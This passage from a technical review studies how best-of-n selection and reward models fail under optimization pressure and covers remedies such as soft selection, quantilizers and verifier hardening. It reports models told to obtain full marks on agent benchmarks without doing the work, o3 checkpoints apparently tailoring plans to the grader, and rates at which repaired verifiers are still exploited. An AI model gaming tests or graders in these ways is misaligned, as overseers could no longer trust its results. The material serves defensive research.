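If the scorer ranks an overrated output first, best-of-n returns it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability of drawing it in a single sample. For output e under scorer A, this is 4% at n = 8, 39% at n = 100 and 99% at n = 1,000. For output a under scorer B, it exceeds 99% at n = 8.

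| Candidates (n) | A: average score | A: true quality | B: average score | B: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.90 | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | practically 0 |

Scorer A helps at first because the excellent output c is much more common than the overrated d and e, so a small pool usually contains c without them. Scorer B does harm from the second candidate onwards. Khalaf and colleagues list four possible effects of stronger selection on true quality: these two patterns, steady improvement, and a decline followed by recovery.

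Scorer B performs worse than scorer A at small n, but its errors are much easier to detect. Its average absolute error on ordinary outputs is 0.46, so a developer who checked a handful of scores by hand would see the problem. Scorer A's is 0.05, and a check of 100 ordinary outputs would miss e 61% of the time. Among the outputs that best-of-1,000 returns, however, A's average absolute error is also 0.90. Developers therefore need to check a scorer on selected outputs as well, because accuracy on ordinary outputs is a weak guide to how it performs under heavy selection.

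### The rise and fall in experiments

Gao and colleagues first measured the whole curve in 2022. Their proposer was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters. The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion. For best-of-n, the gain in true quality followed

R = d(α − βd), with d = √KL,

where α and β depend on the proxy. The team chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, then tested its prediction in a new experiment with up to 60,000 candidates per prompt.

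According to the formula, quality peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Because best-of-n's divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, the decline takes many samples. If quality peaks at n = 10, it returns to the starting level at about n = 740. If it peaks at n = 100, it returns at about n = 5 million. A developer who draws somewhat too many candidates therefore loses little, at least with scorers that follow this curve, which scorer B above does not.

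Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they allowed more selection before true quality fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. Changing the proposer had less effect on the shape of the curve. When a 6-billion-parameter proposer replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter one, true quality started higher but peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and true score was almost the same. This is evidence that the scorer caused the problem, although it comes from only two proposers, neither of which had been trained to exploit a grader.

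A more direct test is to keep the proposer and replace the scorer. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) had Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini answer questions from three benchmarks and used four openly available reward models to pick the best of 8,192 answers. They measured true quality by whether the answer was correct. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with the same model without selection.

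| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K, school mathematics | MMLU, mathematics and chemistry | MATH, harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

The margins of error are about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 points on the other two benchmarks. On GSM8K, selecting from 8,192 candidates made the system clearly worse or clearly better depending only on the reward model. The loss with OASST shows that its highest scores went disproportionately to wrong answers. Its errors were not independent noise, since such noise cannot take accuracy below the starting point. A softer selection rule avoided the loss but brought almost no gain. Size doesn't fully explain the differences between reward models, because LLAMA-RM did much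 better on MATH than the larger ARMO-RM.

Huang and colleagues also prove that rarity magnifies a scorer's average error. Let ε² be the mean squared error on the proposer's ordinary outputs, and let C measure how rare the desired outputs are, so that C = 100 if the aim is to return only a particular 1% of them. No selection method can then guarantee to come closer to the desired quality than

¼ × √(C × ε²).

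With ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is at least 0.125 in the worst case, when the errors occur where they do the most damage.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much training data a scorer needs. They repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and trained Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts. The highest true quality each proxy reached grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, though log M did almost as well (99.0%), while growth in proportion to M explained only 57%.

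Their theory explains this slow progress. A scorer trained on M comparisons has data on at most 2M answers. The theory assumes it has no information about any others, so at best it can pick the top answer among those in its training data. If quality is normally distributed, the gain is at most √(2 log(1 + 2M)) standard deviations, even if every comparison is relevant to the prompt. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit only from 3.8 to 5.2. More data of the same kind makes a reward model more resistant to selection, but each further gain requires many times as much data. The law describes the height of the peak and does not predict how steeply quality falls beyond it.

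### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Tests usually accept or reject a program instead of ranking it, and a common way to use them is to keep sampling until a program passes. If each attempt produces a correct program with probability g and a wrong one that passes with probability f, the program that finally passes is correct with probability

g / (g + f).

The formula does not include the number of attempts, so more computation raises the chance that some program passes without making that program more trustworthy. The same ratio determined the share of exploits in training data filtered by a test.

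*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measures this ceiling on two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The original tests served as the scorer, and much larger hidden test suites stood in for true quality. In one task, the program had to return only the positive numbers from a list. A wrong solution converted every number to an integer and still passed, because the original tests contained only integers. This was an ordinary mistake that the scorer happened to miss, and nobody had designed the program to fool the tests.

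With the same tests, weaker models more often produced wrong solutions that passed. For several of them, even unlimited resampling would not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. But the tests were poor for only some of the tasks, and those tasks accounted for most of the effect. A verifier that never accepts a wrong answer, such as a proof checker, does not impose this limit.

A wrong program that passes can also be worse than no program at all. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct result a benefit of 1 and each false pass a penalty of c, and scored a task as zero if nothing passed. At c = 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even with free computation. On any one task, further attempts raise the expected benefit if the chance of a correct pass, g, is greater than c times the chance of a false pass, f, and lower it otherwise. Easy tasks mostly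 pass within a few attempts, and after that nearly all passes come from hard tasks, where false passes are more common.

Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with g = 0.8 and f = 0.02, and half are hard, with g and f both 0.01. At c = 4, the average benefit per task is 0.35 with one attempt, peaks at 0.40 with two, and is negative from 44 attempts onwards. The proposer and scorer stay the same, but more attempts shift the accepted programs towards the hard tasks, where the tests are least reliable.

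### A search for the rater's mistakes

The proposers in these experiments did not try to fool the scorer, but Alex Turner's essay *Don't Align Agents to Evaluations of Plans* (2022) describes agents that have a reason to. In the design he criticises, one part of an agent rates plans and another searches for the plan with the highest rating. Some conceivable plans would get a very high rating by misleading the rater, without producing a good result. An honest plan's rating is limited by what the plan can actually achieve, but a misleading plan's rating has no comparable limit, so a thorough enough search will prefer the misleading plan. Turner concludes that such an agent is searching for its rater's mistakes. He contrasts a child who wants to work hard at school with one who has a motive to deceive his mother because he wants her to judge that he works hard.

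One objection is that any agent that plans has to compare its options somehow, so whatever it wants still acts as a rating. Turner replies that an agent's own values guide its search without being what it tries to maximize. Someone who cares about a friend's health may misjudge what is good for the friend, but does not look for ways to be misled about it. On this view, imperfect values need not lead to exploitation, whereas an imperfect rating does if the agent is trying to raise it.

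The argument also assumes a much stronger search than most reranking performs. Best-of-n compares only samples from a model that mostly writes ordinary plans, so the rater needs to be right only about those samples. The evidence supports this reply for moderate selection, since three of the four reward models in Huang and colleagues' comparison still improved accuracy on every benchmark with 8,192 candidates. It is less reassuring when the proposer tailors its plans to the grader, as the late o3 checkpoints in Højmark and colleagues' experiments appeared to do. Such a proposer does part of the search before selection starts, so even a small pool may contain plans that target the rater's weak points.

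Another possible reply is that developers can look for the rater's mistakes and correct them before the search finds them. If Turner's argument is right, though, a stronger search will find others.

### Repairing the scorer

Automated repair tests that prediction. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first audited 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents. They asked three leading models to get full marks without doing the work, and the models succeeded in 409 of the task environments, or 22%.

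The repair method first moves the verifier into a separate environment and copies in only the files the agent was supposed to produce. A model then attacks the verifier with full access to its code, and a second model proposes a fix for each successful attack. The system accepts a fix only if known honest solutions still pass, a fresh agent can still solve the task from the original instructions, and a reviewer finds that the fix preserves the meaning of the task. The next attack targets the repaired verifier.

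The small model GPT-5.6-Luna made the repairs on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, and three stronger models then attacked the results. The table gives success rates per attempt before and after the repairs.

| Attacking model | Attacks without hints | Attacks with access to the verifier's code | Tasks solved in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 49.3% | 90.5% → 92.5% |
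| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 40.2% | 80.7% → 79.1% |

A weaker model can thus make a scorer much harder for stronger models to exploit, with almost no harm to honest work. Repeated attacks were important because fixing known exploits left others open. When Zeng and colleagues instead collected up to 15 successful attacks per task and repaired them all at once, with the same checks on the fix, Opus 5 still succeeded in 83.3% of attempts with access to the code, compared with 63.1% after the full loop.

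The remaining weaknesses are unevenly spread. After the repairs, Opus 5 succeeded without hints on 17.6% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. Its success rate over all attempts was 12.1%, so it must have succeeded in about two thirds of its attempts on those tasks. The models were instructed to cheat, so these rates don't describe normal use. But if a proposer did exploit the verifier at that rate, a pool of eight candidates for one of the vulnerable tasks would almost certainly contain a successful exploit, while on most other tasks the repaired verifier would probably reject all eight.

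## The selection rule: how hard it searches and how it can be softened

Repairing a scorer rarely removes all its errors, so developers may also want to limit how strongly the system favours high scores. They can compare fewer candidates or use a rule that does not always take the highest score. Neither change requires retraining the proposer or the scorer.

### Selection at every turn

An agent that chooses among several candidates at every action applies optimization pressure many times in one attempt. The chain rule for KL divergence gives the total. Write a_t for the command at turn t and h_t for everything that came before it. For an attempt of T turns,

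KL(whole attempt) = the sum, over turns t = 1 to T, of the average of KL(q(a_t | h_t) ‖ π(a_t | h_t)),

where the average runs over the histories that the system with selection produces. The environment's replies add nothing to the sum, because the environment responds to a given command in the same way with or without selection.

With eight candidates per turn, each turn adds at most 1.20 nats, so 34 turns add at most about 41. Choosing once among whole attempts would require about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ attempts to reach the same cap. Choosing among eight whole attempts of 34 turns samples as many commands (272) as choosing at every turn, but its cap is only 1.20 nats.

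The 41 nats are an upper bound. At many turns an agent has only a few sensible commands, so its eight candidates repeat each other and selection changes little.

The accumulation matters most for exploits that take several steps. Suppose an exploit takes one command, which the proposer writes with probability 0.001 at each turn, and the scorer always ranks it first. The agent uses the exploit in 3.3% of 34-turn runs without selection and 24% with best-of-8, whether the system selects at every turn or among whole attempts. Suppose instead that the exploit takes three particular commands in a row, each with probability 0.1. Without selection, the agent completes it 0.1% of the time. Choosing among eight whole attempts raises this to 0.8%, but choosing at every turn raises it to 18%. The 18% figure assumes that the scorer favours each of the three commands, even before the exploit has achieved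 anything.

### Soft best-of-n

*Soft best-of-n* draws n candidates and picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores. Candidate i, with score r_i, wins with probability

e^(λr_i) / (e^(λr_1) + … + e^(λr_n)).

The inverse temperature λ sets how strongly the rule favors high scores. At λ = 0 the rule is equally likely to pick any candidate, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. In a pool with seven honest answers that score 0.8 and one exploit that scores 1.0, the rule picks the exploit 12.5% of the time at λ = 0, 28% at λ = 5 and 89% at λ = 20.

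Soft selection limits the chance of picking an excellent honest answer as much as that of picking an exploit with the same score, so it loses quality when the scorer's errors are harmless. In the earlier example with independent normal errors of the same variance as quality, ordinary selection keeps improving quality as n grows. But soft selection with λ = 1 never gains more than one standard deviation of quality, about what ordinary best-of-8 achieves.

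A system can also soften its choice by adding random noise to each score and then taking the highest. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution with scale σ, this is exactly soft best-of-n with λ = 1/σ. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) uses this noise to protect the people whose preferences were used to train the reward model. Without it, someone could query the system repeatedly and work out from its choices whether a particular comparison was in the training data.

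Their guarantee, *differential privacy*, limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. The limit is a factor of e^b, where b is the privacy budget, and a smaller b means more privacy. If one person's data can change a score by at most Δ, the noise must have a scale of at least 2Δ/b. Noise also affects quality. With normally distributed errors and enough candidates, the shortfall in average true quality is at most on the order of

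σC + ε²/σ + ε√C,

where ε² and C are, as before, the scorer's mean squared error and the rarity of the desired outputs. Too much noise wastes the scorer's information and too little lets the system exploit its errors. The best scale is σ = ε/√C, so privacy costs no quality if b is at least 2Δ√C/ε. In Jain and colleagues' example, with ε = 0.35, Δ = 0.1 and C = 2, this threshold is about 0.8.

This result is hard to use in practice because developers usually don't know C, and the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the range of scores divided by σ. With scores from 0 to 5 and σ = 1, the guarantee becomes useful only above about 10,000 candidates. Soft selection on raw scores also gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors. If one candidate's score is 100 points above the rest, its odds are e^(100λ) times better, so the rule almost always selects it even when λ is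 small.

### How to tune the strength of selection

Khalaf and colleagues avoid the problem of extreme scores by converting each score into a percentile u, from 0 for the proposer's lowest-scoring output to 1 for its highest. An outlier then has no advantage beyond its rank. If Q(u) is the average true quality of outputs at percentile u, best-of-n achieves an average quality of

∫₀¹ Q(u) × n u^(n−1) du.

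Their tuning method, HedgeTune, needs proxy scores and true scores for a sample of outputs. The true scores might come from a stronger but more expensive judge. The method estimates Q and finds the n at which average quality stops rising. For soft best-of-n, it finds the λ at which percentile and true quality are uncorrelated among the selected outputs. Beyond that point, favoring higher scores makes the output worse.

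The team also introduced *Best-of-Poisson*, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and returns the best of that many candidates. For uniformly distributed scores, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest that any method can achieve at the same average proxy score. But this efficiency does not protect against rare exploits. If each candidate has probability p of being an exploit that the scorer ranks first, Best-of-Poisson returns an exploit with probability 1 − (1 − p)e^(−μp). For p = 0.001 and an average of 100 candidates, that is 9.5%, the same as ordinary best-of-100.

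The shape of the quality curve determines whether tuning is safe. According to Khalaf and colleagues, quality steadily improves as selection gets stronger if Q rises at both ends of the score range, and steadily declines if Q falls at both. If Q rises at the bottom and falls at the top, quality peaks and then declines; if Q falls at the bottom and rises at the top, quality declines and then recovers. They state that the curve can turn at most once for any bounded measure of quality, but this is true only if Q itself turns at most once. Suppose the correct answers lie between the 50th and 95th percentiles and in the top 0.1%, and all other answers are wrong. Best-of-n is then right 45% of the time at n = 1, 74% at n = 3, 10% at n = 100 and almost always at n = 10,000. A peak in a small calibration sample therefore doesn't show what happens at much larger n.

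One experiment used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a proxy that was misleading only for the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. Another experiment trained small proxy reward models on preference labels from a larger one, with up to a quarter of the labels wrong, and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. In cases where best-of-n's true reward rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew, tuned soft selection stayed at the peak reward. Where the proxy consistently favoured worse answers, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the scorer. Researchers have also tested soft selection on robots.

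### Rules that distrust unusual answers

The scorer's errors tend to be largest on outputs unlike those it learned from, so a selection rule can reduce exploitation by limiting how far it favours rare outputs. The softer rule that Huang and colleagues tested against best-of-n, called InferenceTimePessimism, multiplies the proposer's probability for each output by

w = max(0, (score − c)/β).

Outputs that score below the cutoff c are never selected. Above it, the weight grows linearly with the score, rather than exponentially as in soft best-of-n. The parameter β controls how cautious the rule is, and the system chooses c so that the new probabilities add up to one. This rule gives the best tradeoff between the average score and the *chi-squared divergence*, a measure of distance from the proposer that penalizes large increases in probability more heavily than KL does. If scores run from 0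 to R, the rule can make an output at most 1 + R/β times as likely as it was under the proposer.

The system first draws a batch of candidates to estimate c. It then goes through candidates in turn and accepts each with probability proportional to w. Using more candidates brings the result closer to the intended distribution without making selection more aggressive.

Huang and colleagues compared the softer rule with best-of-8,192. The softer rule had the higher average in eight of the twelve combinations of reward model and benchmark, but its advantage clearly exceeded the margins of error only for OASST on GSM8K. The setup also favoured the softer rule, because the team reported results for its best β but did not tune n for best-of-n.

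Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalize individual answers that look unfamiliar. They train a small network on ordinary answers from the proposer to predict the reward model's internal activity. Its predictions tend to be poor for unusual answers, so the system subtracts a constant multiple of the squared prediction error from each answer's score and picks the answer with the highest result. Strictly speaking, this changes the scorer and keeps the usual selection rule.

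The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to propose up to 512 candidates and OASST as the reward model. The team trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K's school mathematics problems, so the other two benchmarks test whether it works on unfamiliar tasks. Each cell shows peak accuracy, then accuracy at 512 candidates.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Reward model with penalty |
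|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty reduced the damage from large candidate pools on all three benchmarks. But on the two harder ones, choosing the most familiar answer without the reward model worked better than using the reward model with the penalty. The reward model's scores were misleading on those benchmarks, and the penalty only partly compensated.

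The predictor has to learn the reward model's features. When Yu and colleagues used a randomly initialized network as the predictor's target, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 candidates never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for their method's best setting. Larger predictors fitted the training answers more closely but did slightly worse at selection, probably because they also predicted unusual answers well.

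One example suggests that the penalty partly works by enforcing the expected format. The reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first among 1,000 even though it didn't end in the required form, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. But the penalty depends on how familiar an answer looks rather than how good it is, so an exploit that the proposer often writes receives little penalty.

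*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the answers that occur often among the n samples, then chooses those with the highest scores. With a suitable threshold, this excludes an exploit that turns up once in a thousand draws, however large n becomes. The method outperformed both best-of-n and majority voting on mathematics problems. It relies on answers repeating, which is common for short numerical answers but rare for long texts.

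### Two verdicts on best-of-n

Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that best-of-n can get worse as n grows, and that even with the best n, it can do worse than other rules. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) proved that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is essentially optimal. These results are compatible because they use different definitions of a good scorer and a good outcome.

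| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer's error | Mean squared difference from true quality | Share of pairs ranked wrongly, with half weight for ties |
| Goal | High average true quality | High win rate against an ordinary output |
| Rarity of the desired outputs | Average ratio of their desired probability to the proposer's | Amount by which their desired probability exceeds M times the proposer's |
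| Best-of-n with the best n | Can be suboptimal | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-n with too large an n | Can get worse | Can get worse |

Both papers measure the scorer's error on the proposer's ordinary outputs and compare the system with some better policy. Huang and colleagues call the shortfall in average quality *regret*. For quality between 0 and 1, they show that best-of-n's regret is at most on the order of

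C × log(1/ε)/n + ε√n.

A larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer, which shrinks the first term, but it is also more likely to contain an overrated one, which increases the second. The team constructed cases in which regret grows like ε√n, and others in which no n brings it below the order of ε^(2/3), although InferenceTimePessimism achieves the order of ε. With ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 0.046 compared with 0.01.

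This disadvantage disappears if the better policy never makes any single output much more likely than the proposer does. Tuned best-of-n is then close to optimal for average quality too. That condition holds for questions with right and wrong answers if correct answers are reasonably common, which may explain why the softer rule helped so little in the 2025 experiments.

Sriraman and Block argue that average quality often has no clear meaning, since people judge open-ended answers by comparing them. In their analysis, the shortfall in win rate is at most on the order of

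n × δ × log(1/δ) + a term for desired outputs that n draws are likely to miss,

where δ is the share of pairs that the scorer ranks wrongly. They show that no selection method can do much better in general, and that InferenceTimePessimism can do much worse by this measure. Their paper contains proofs but no experiments.

The verdicts differ because a win rate ignores how bad a loss is. If a system returns a disastrous answer 1% of the time, its win rate falls by at most one percentage point, whether the answer wastes a minute or deletes a database, but its average quality can fall by any amount. Sriraman and Block themselves show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss in average quality. Their assumptions are reasonable for choosing the more helpful of two chat answers, but those of Huang and colleagues fit better for exploits and unsafe actions, where severity matters.

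Ordinary best-of-n is a good choice if developers can measure true quality on the tasks that matter and set n accordingly. If the best n varies from prompt to prompt, or someone might later increase n because computation has become cheaper, a rule with a separate setting for the strength of selection is safer. Developers can also apply such a rule to the candidates that pass a safety filter.

### Quantilizers

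Sriraman and Block propose a simple rule of this kind. The system draws n candidates, keeps the best n/M, and returns one of those at random. With M fixed, a larger n makes the estimate of the top 1/M more accurate but doesn't make selection stricter.

The same idea appeared a decade earlier in work on the safety of hypothetical powerful agents. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced a proposal by Jessica Taylor, a researcher there, for *quantilizers* as a safer alternative to agents that maximize a score. She was concerned that a score may leave out things people care about. For instance, an agent that aimed only to make money on the stock market would ignore whether it caused a crash.

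A q-quantilizer ranks the outputs of a base distribution by score and returns a random one from the top share q, so M in Sriraman and Block's rule corresponds to 1/q. Outputs in that share become 1/q times as likely as before and all others become impossible. For any kind of harm that is never negative, therefore,

average harm after selection ≤ (1/q) × average harm of the base distribution.

If a proposer causes $10,000 of damage once in a million outputs, its average harm is one cent per output. With q = 0.01, the average after selection is at most one dollar, even if the scorer is completely wrong about which outputs cause damage. The same bound holds for best-of-n with n in place of 1/q, but it rises whenever someone enlarges the pool.

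The table shows how often best-of-n and a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% each return an exploit that the scorer ranks first.

| Rule | Exploit rate p | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Top 1% | 0.001 | 9.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Best-of-n | 0.01 | 63% | over 99.9% | practically 100% |
| Top 1% | 0.01 | 63% | 88% | 96% |

The quantilizer works well when exploits are a much smaller share of the proposer's candidates than q, the top share it samples from. If the exploits' share p is as large as q, they can fill the entire top share, and the rule gives almost no protection. Its safety depends on a proposer that rarely produces harmful candidates, and reinforcement learning with flawed tests can make such candidates more common.

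*When to use quantilization* justifies the bound by arguing that people who write a reward function may forget some failures, but are unlikely to forget mistakes they often make themselves. Imitating their ordinary behaviour therefore avoids many harms that the score leaves out. The usual guarantee applies when the factors missing from the score can only make an outcome worse. If these factors can also bring large benefits, the quantilizer may miss those benefits.

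Repeated selection also weakens the guarantee. An agent that picks from the top eighth at each of 34 turns could make a particular sequence of commands up to 8³⁴ times as likely, or about 5 × 10³⁰. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to Markov decision processes, a standard model of repeated decisions. Its algorithm finds the best quantilizing policy in polynomial time, so the computation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

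### Is the search itself the danger?

Quantilizers are designed on the assumption that strong optimization is hazardous even when nobody has found a particular flaw in the score. Veedrac's essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* takes this view further. It imagines a developer who builds a system from a text-predicting model, deliberately limits its abilities, and therefore believes it is safe. In the essay's metaphor, the danger comes from the pursuit of an optimal result, and agents are only the means by which it does harm. If so, removing agency from the model would not be enough to make it safe. One commenter rejects the essay's claim that agency and optimization power are independent, and objects that its argument relies on intuition and metaphor.

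In the opening example, no amount of search produces an exploit if the proposer never writes one (p = 0) or the scorer never ranks one first (s = 0). If p is one in a billion, best-of-8 returns an exploit less than once in 100 million runs, and a 50% chance of returning one would take 693 million candidates. At the pool sizes most systems use, search increases a risk that the proposer and scorer have already created.

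The essay's argument becomes stronger as the search grows. A language model gives almost any text some small probability, so a large enough pool will contain whatever the scorer ranks highest. Reinforcement learning with a hundred million attempts comes much closer to this than a choice among eight answers. Selection at every turn also comes much closer if the scorer consistently favours each step of an exploit.

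Limiting the search also has a practical advantage, because developers know n exactly but can only estimate p and s. Even if Claude Opus 4.5 used exploits at a rate of 1.3%, which Thaman's tests could not rule out, only 10% of pools of eight candidates would contain an exploit.

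## How the pairing of proposer and scorer changes the errors

Developers can estimate p by testing the proposer alone, but s, the share of the proposer's exploits that the scorer ranks first, depends on both models. A scorer may catch one proposer's exploits or ordinary mistakes and miss another's. Most experiments on pairing use ordinary mistakes, because it is easy to count the wrong answers a scorer accepts when the questions have known answers.

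### What a scorer's approval is worth

A scorer that only accepts or rejects answers is often called a *verifier*. Its *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of wrong answers it rejects. The remaining wrong answers, 1 − TNR, are false acceptances. If the proposer is right with probability a, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

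precision = a × TPR / (a × TPR + (1 − a) × (1 − TNR)).

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines *verifier gain* as the improvement in accuracy from returning only accepted answers, which equals the verifier's precision minus the proposer's accuracy, *a*.

Suppose one verifier checks answers from two proposers.

| | Proposer A | Proposer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without a verifier | 50% | 80% |
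| True positive rate | 90% | 100% |
| True negative rate | 80% | 25% |
| Verifier's accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Correct among accepted answers | 81.8% | 84.2% |
| Verifier gain | 31.8 points | 4.2 points |

The verifier's verdicts are right 85% of the time for both A and B, yet it helps A a great deal and B hardly at all. This is partly because B has less room to improve, but B would still gain 15.2 points if the verifier caught 80% of its errors, as it does with A. B makes fewer mistakes than A, but the verifier misses more of them, 15 per 100 attempts compared with 10.

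A verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by TPR/(1 − TNR). Raising TPR from 90% to 100% improves those odds by a ninth, whereas cutting the false acceptance rate (1 − TNR) from 20% to 10% doubles them. A verifier that already accepts most correct answers can therefore improve the odds much further only by accepting fewer of this proposer's wrong ones.

Verifier gain can overstate the improvement from repeated sampling because it pools easy and hard questions. If a proposer always solves half of the questions and almost never solves the rest, and a verifier accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones, precision is 91% and verifier gain is 41 points. But a system that resamples until the verifier accepts an answer will still get nearly every hard question wrong, so its accuracy stays at about 50%. Lu and colleagues compared verifier gain with the improvement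 from actual resampling across 144 pairs of models, with up to ten attempts per question. The two were strongly correlated, so verifier gain is useful for ranking pairs even where it gets the size of the improvement wrong.

A verifier's strictness also varies with the kind of task. According to *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged coding agents strictly, often treating optional conditions as requirements, but was more lenient on research tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern, so testing either model on only one kind of task would have given a misleading measure of its leniency.

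### Verifiers accept more errors from similar models

Lu and colleagues tested 37 openly available models on nine benchmarks, including school mathematics, Sudoku and factual questions. Each verifier read a question and a proposed answer, reasoned about them, and judged whether the answer was correct. Gains from verification were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked answers from another model family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

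The team also measured resemblance directly, by converting the solutions of 12 models into numerical vectors and comparing them. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more of the proposer's wrong answers the verifier accepted, both within and across families. Across families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose. But the study did not vary similarity on its own, and models that write similar solutions may also have similar training data and abilities.

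Shared mistakes are a likely cause. Suppose a verifier solves each question itself and accepts any answer that matches its own. It then accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. If it fails on a share b of the questions the proposer got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the proposer in a share c of those failures, it accepts b × c of the proposer's wrong answers, and both b and c depend on which proposer and verifier are paired.

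Models from different developers can share many mistakes too. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. At a 60% agreement rate (c = 0.6), a verifier that failed on half of the questions the proposer missed would accept 30% of the proposer's wrong answers.

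The gains from self-checking are also small because newer models already check their work as they write. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The errors left in the newer models' answers are presumably those the model has trouble detecting, so asking for another check helps little.

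Gains were also larger in mathematics and logic than in factual recall. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku against the rules without solving it, but checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as supplying it.

### Weak and strong proposers under the same verifier

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge answers from the same 15 models to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning. To measure error detection fairly, they used only questions that every proposer had answered wrongly at least once.

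Nearly every verifier detected a smaller share of errors from stronger proposers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every correct answer, its approval would multiply the odds of correctness by 3.1 for the first proposer and by only 1.2 for the second. Since the verifier and the questions stayed the same, the difference comes from the answers. Similarity may contribute here, because the verifier and the stronger proposer are both Qwen models, but the pattern also appeared with verifiers from other families.

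Zhou and colleagues analyzed nearly 99,000 wrong answers to find the reason. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves, made basic arithmetic errors or failed to give a final answer. Stronger models tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Verifiers accepted these consistent but wrong solutions more often.

Question difficulty mainly affected how often verifiers rejected correct answers. They did so more on hard questions, often because they had solved the question wrongly themselves. GPT-4o had made such a mistake in 39% of its wrongful rejections on those questions.

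With GPT-4o as a fixed verifier, a weaker proposer could become nearly as accurate as a stronger one. On 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B before filtering and 2.5 points more accurate afterwards. Over all the questions, filtering closed less of the gap between a weak and a strong model, mostly 30–50%.

When the proposer was strong, a better verifier helped little. GPT-4o was only slightly more useful as a verifier than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither raised accuracy by more than about ten points. Developers who upgrade the proposer and keep the same verifier may therefore get fewer errors overall, but a larger share of those errors will pass its check. If exploits follow the same pattern, a better proposer would also write exploits that are harder to catch.

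### Varying the filter and the proposer separately

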